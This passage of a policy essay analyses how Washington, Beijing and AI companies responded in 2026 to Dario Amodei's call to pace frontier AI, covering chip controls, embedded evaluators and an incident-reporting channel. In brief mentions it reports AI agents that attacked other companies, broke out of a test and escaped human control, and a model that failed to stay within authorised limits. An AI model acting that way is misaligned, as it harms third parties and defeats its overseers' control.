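President Trump rejected the idea the next day while visiting Ireland. He said that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the danger and that he wanted to keep America's lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. He also called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Two weeks later he still said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported.

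The New Indian Express answered Trump's question by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. Large companies can afford to comply with rules that would ruin a small competitor. By this argument, Amodei's interest in regulation is unsurprising, but it is not evidence that the rules would protect the public.

House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 15 September that the United States would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium on AI development, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI companies to be accountable for what they created but also thought staying ahead was important. Qi (2026) reports both remarks in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, citing Reuters.

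Johnson rejected a moratorium, which Amodei had not requested. Amodei had said explicitly that pacing did not mean halting. He needed Congress or the administration to let companies coordinate and to require them to admit evaluators. By arguing against a moratorium, Johnson could dismiss the essay without saying whether he opposed either measure.

The companies' restraint may have helped him. If Anthropic and OpenAI would admit evaluators without a law, a legislator could cite them as proof that no law was needed. Amodei himself later argued against relying entirely on self-regulation by large technology companies.

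Other members of Congress wanted new rules, which led to Senator Bernie Sanders's bill against developing superintelligence. But according to an article on Rep. Lieu's website, many senior Democrats said privately that publishing a bill on the most advanced AI before the next Congress, when they expected to control the House, would not help them. Because their reluctance was partly about timing, it is weaker evidence than Trump's statements are of whether Congress would eventually accept a limit.

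### Why Beijing saw containment

Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The foreign ministry urged people to drop "fear-mongering and confrontation", according to the cryptocurrency news site CoinGape (*China Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Plan*).

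The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Its article *Targeting China's AI* listed three measures against China: the ban on chips and equipment, a crackdown on distillation (training one model on the answers of another), and better security to prevent model theft. The article said Amodei wanted to hold China back first and negotiate afterwards.

Some accounts overstated the phrase's authority. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, attributed it to Xi Jinping, but it came from a newspaper commentary. Still, the ministries' statements were also hostile.

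Amodei might want chip controls even if his concern for safety was sincere. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead and slow to two-thirds of their usual speed for a year. They will make eight months' progress while Chinese companies make twelve, so their lead will shrink to five months. If chip controls also slow the Chinese companies to two-thirds speed, the lead will stay at nine months. If the controls halve the Chinese companies' speed, the lead will grow to eleven months.

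The controls therefore make it easier for Washington to accept a slowdown, but by slowing China without its consent. Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, summarised the third step as seeking coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Beijing had little reason to make concessions if they would not have loosened the controls.

Chinese researchers also saw commercial motives. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, which are often much cheaper. In June, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) had pointed out that Anthropic reportedly filed to go public only days before it published a report on AI that builds itself. The paper treated that report as a call for laboratories to slow down or pause, but Anthropic said in July that the report pointed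 to the need for tools to control the pace.

Complaints about chips also came from outside China. The New Indian Express applied a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which a leader and a follower each decide whether to race or pause. In one of the four outcomes, the leader pauses and the follower races to catch up. The follower stops racing if its fear of a catastrophe grows, but not if it has fewer chips. Yet Amodei, the newspaper observed, had written three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident information with Beijing.

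The newspaper also doubted that anyone could verify the speed limit. Satellites could count the missiles that SALT limited, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Beijing's public objections were mostly about American motives, though it could have cited the verification problem as a practical reason to refuse.

### Signals, or responses to accidents?

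The companies did restrain themselves in some ways during 2026. Knowing why they did so helps in judging whether the restraint signaled their intentions.

| Restraint | Reason given | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused training, July | Its agents had attacked other companies | Training of its own models |
| Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators, September | Others should be able to check their safety work | Confidentiality, but not speed |
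| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, September | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests | A public release planned for October |
| Anthropic delayed training its next model, November | It wanted to improve security and alignment | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic barred new frontier models from helping to build others for 14 days, November | People should have time to study them first | Part of its own research |

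OpenAI paused training and shelved a release in response to failures. Altman said the July breach had forced the company to pause its training, and OpenAI stopped training its latest models again in September after further incidents, the Associated Press reported. The report on GPT-6.1 Astra came from the Wall Street Journal, via Reuters. A company that cared only about lawsuits and its reputation might have made the same decisions, so these decisions are weak evidence that OpenAI would slow down when nothing had gone wrong.

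Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators was less closely tied to one accident. The evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and would publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information but not cut a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Infobae objected that this would let others check what Anthropic was doing without slowing the company down.

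In November, Amodei said Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. But Zvi found in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies were not giving evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. The more fully a company keeps its promise of access, the stronger the evidence that it is sincere, because an insincere company has more to hide.

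The steps Anthropic announced on 30 November are the best candidates for costly signals. Amodei said no safety or security incident had triggered the delay in training, and he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. He called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse. Google, meanwhile, had released four frontier models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

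The delay was probably much less substantial as a way to slow AI. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since Anthropic's research would continue during the wait. He estimated that repeating the 14-day wait for every new model would postpone AI that could do all AI research by about two weeks, and AI that could do nearly all office work by about four weeks. These figures come from a model with wide uncertainty, and he thought the first was somewhat too low.

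Investors did not seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading, according to Reuters figures in Parekh (2026), *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. One morning's price is weak evidence, and the shares had fallen the week before. But if showing restraint raises a company's value, even a company that does not care about safety has a reason to show restraint.

In February 2026, Anthropic had withdrawn a stronger promise. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but under its new policy it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported. The old pledge would have required the most sacrifice when Anthropic lacked such a lead, because close rivals could overtake it during a pause. Rivals therefore have reason to expect Anthropic to drop the new measures if they come to require a large sacrifice.

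The February decision and Amodei's later argument both rest on the belief that a company achieves little by stopping alone. Amodei also wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. But Anthropic would judge that itself, so outsiders cannot easily tell in advance whether the promise will ever restrain it.

### What followed in Washington and Beijing

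On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue. Less than two weeks earlier, Trump had dismissed the call to slow down. Neither government had agreed to slow AI, but Amodei welcomed the channel.

His essay is unlikely to have caused the dialogue. Within days of its publication, NDTV reported in an article on the Chinese reaction that the two governments were already planning to discuss the safety of advanced AI in mid-September. Such talks usually take longer than that to arrange. The employees' letter could have had some influence, because it called for an international effort in July. But the letter concerned ways to slow AI down, and the governments agreed on ways to report accidents, as one would expect if the Hugging Face attack had worried them more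 than the letter did.

The calls more plausibly influenced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that on 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed this voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei later said that the accord recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators, which he had proposed 17 days earlier. No law enforces the accord, and it closely fits Johnson's view that companies can regulate themselves.

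The accident probably also contributed to the agreement. Outside checks on an AI company are an obvious response to agents that have broken out of a test, and officials could have thought of them without Amodei's essay. He may have influenced the form of the agreement more than the decision to have one. Trump could also sign it without slowing AI development, the part of Amodei's request that he had refused.

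Congress had moved less. On 30 November Amodei was still proposing an outline of a law, with five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and government power to control the pace of the most advanced AI. For the speed limit, he suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic's own wait was less than 15 days.

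This second request depended much less on Beijing. Lifland noticed that Amodei rarely mentioned international coordination, and thought Amodei was wrong to suggest that the United States could make the risks very small by itself. Lifland believed that making them that small would require slowing down for many years, far longer than the American lead. He wanted the United States to pause its AI research first, to "signal seriousness to China", then negotiate, and resume slowly only if Beijing seemed determined to race.

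That resembles Kydd's idea of costly reassurance, but Amodei called stopping or pausing "infeasible and undesirable". He feared that authoritarian states would get ahead, did not want to lose the benefits of AI, and thought it possible to build AI safely. Zvi wanted him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. Without an answer, Beijing cannot tell whether agreeing to a full pause would lead to one.

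Others questioned whether China's consent was necessary. mtslive's *America First* argued that only the United States could produce the most advanced models, and asked whether it could set the pace by itself. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* added that American limits would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to draw on. If so, a Chinese refusal would be a weaker reason for Americans to reject limits. But the longer the limits lasted, the more likely China would be to catch up.

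Amodei's new proposal also brought new opponents. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that it had no plan for controlling the officials who would control AI. He also thought that rules only large companies could afford to follow would let them keep out competitors. Amodei had already agreed with part of this criticism in principle, since he wanted a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary government decisions.

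### How the four views fare

The 2026 calls do not look like attempts to get Washington or Beijing blamed for refusing. Amodei praised the White House's later steps. After Trump refused, Altman tried to win him over by hinting, according to Alberto, that an agreement could earn him the Nobel Peace Prize.

Amodei addressed his demand for chip controls to Washington and had a reason for it apart from provoking China, though it resembled what Nogee called a joker because Beijing was bound to reject it. Even so, each side shifted blame to the other. Johnson cited competition with China as a reason not to stop, and Global Times cited the chip controls as evidence that the United States wanted to dominate AI. Each side could justify its refusal to its own public without claiming that AI was safe.

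Any effect the calls had on the public is hard to separate from the effect of the accident. In a discussion in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun said that existing anger about data centres had merged with alarm over agents that escaped human control. She also credited Sanders and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic with a warning shortly before Amodei's essay. Warnings probably reached more people because they could now point to an attack. The polls had already shown majorities worried about the pace of AI, so the calls may have done more to put those worries on the agenda than to create them.

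The calls had their clearest effect on another AI company. Altman matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators within a day, much as Osgood hoped a rival would respond to a small unilateral step. Altman was already sympathetic, having said in July that the world might have to pace AI. Osgood would have expected both sides to take larger steps next, but on 2 December, two days after Anthropic announced its delay, it was too early to know whether anyone would match the delay.

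There is little sign that the calls improved Beijing's opinion of the callers. The dialogue could still lead to more, but Amodei deserves little credit for it, given how it began. Chinese officials could not easily verify Anthropic's restraint in November, and the company's public arguments for chip controls gave them a reason to discount it. Offering something in return for a Chinese slowdown would have been a better way to reassure Beijing.

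No government slowed AI down, and hostility to the idea became louder in both capitals after 12 September. But some of that hostility predated Amodei's essay. Trump already wanted to win the race, and Chinese officials had long resented American chip controls. The refusals also did not block smaller measures, since the incident channel and the accord came within three weeks of the essay. That counts against the fear that a sweeping request would crowd out smaller ones.

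A greater danger may be that Washington will accept only half of the proposal. Amodei supports three bills that would tighten chip controls, according to Zvi, and politicians who want to beat China can vote for them without accepting any limit on American companies. If Congress passed the chip bills but no speed limit, China would have more reason to distrust American talk of safety, and Amodei's call would have helped the side that Trump already supported.
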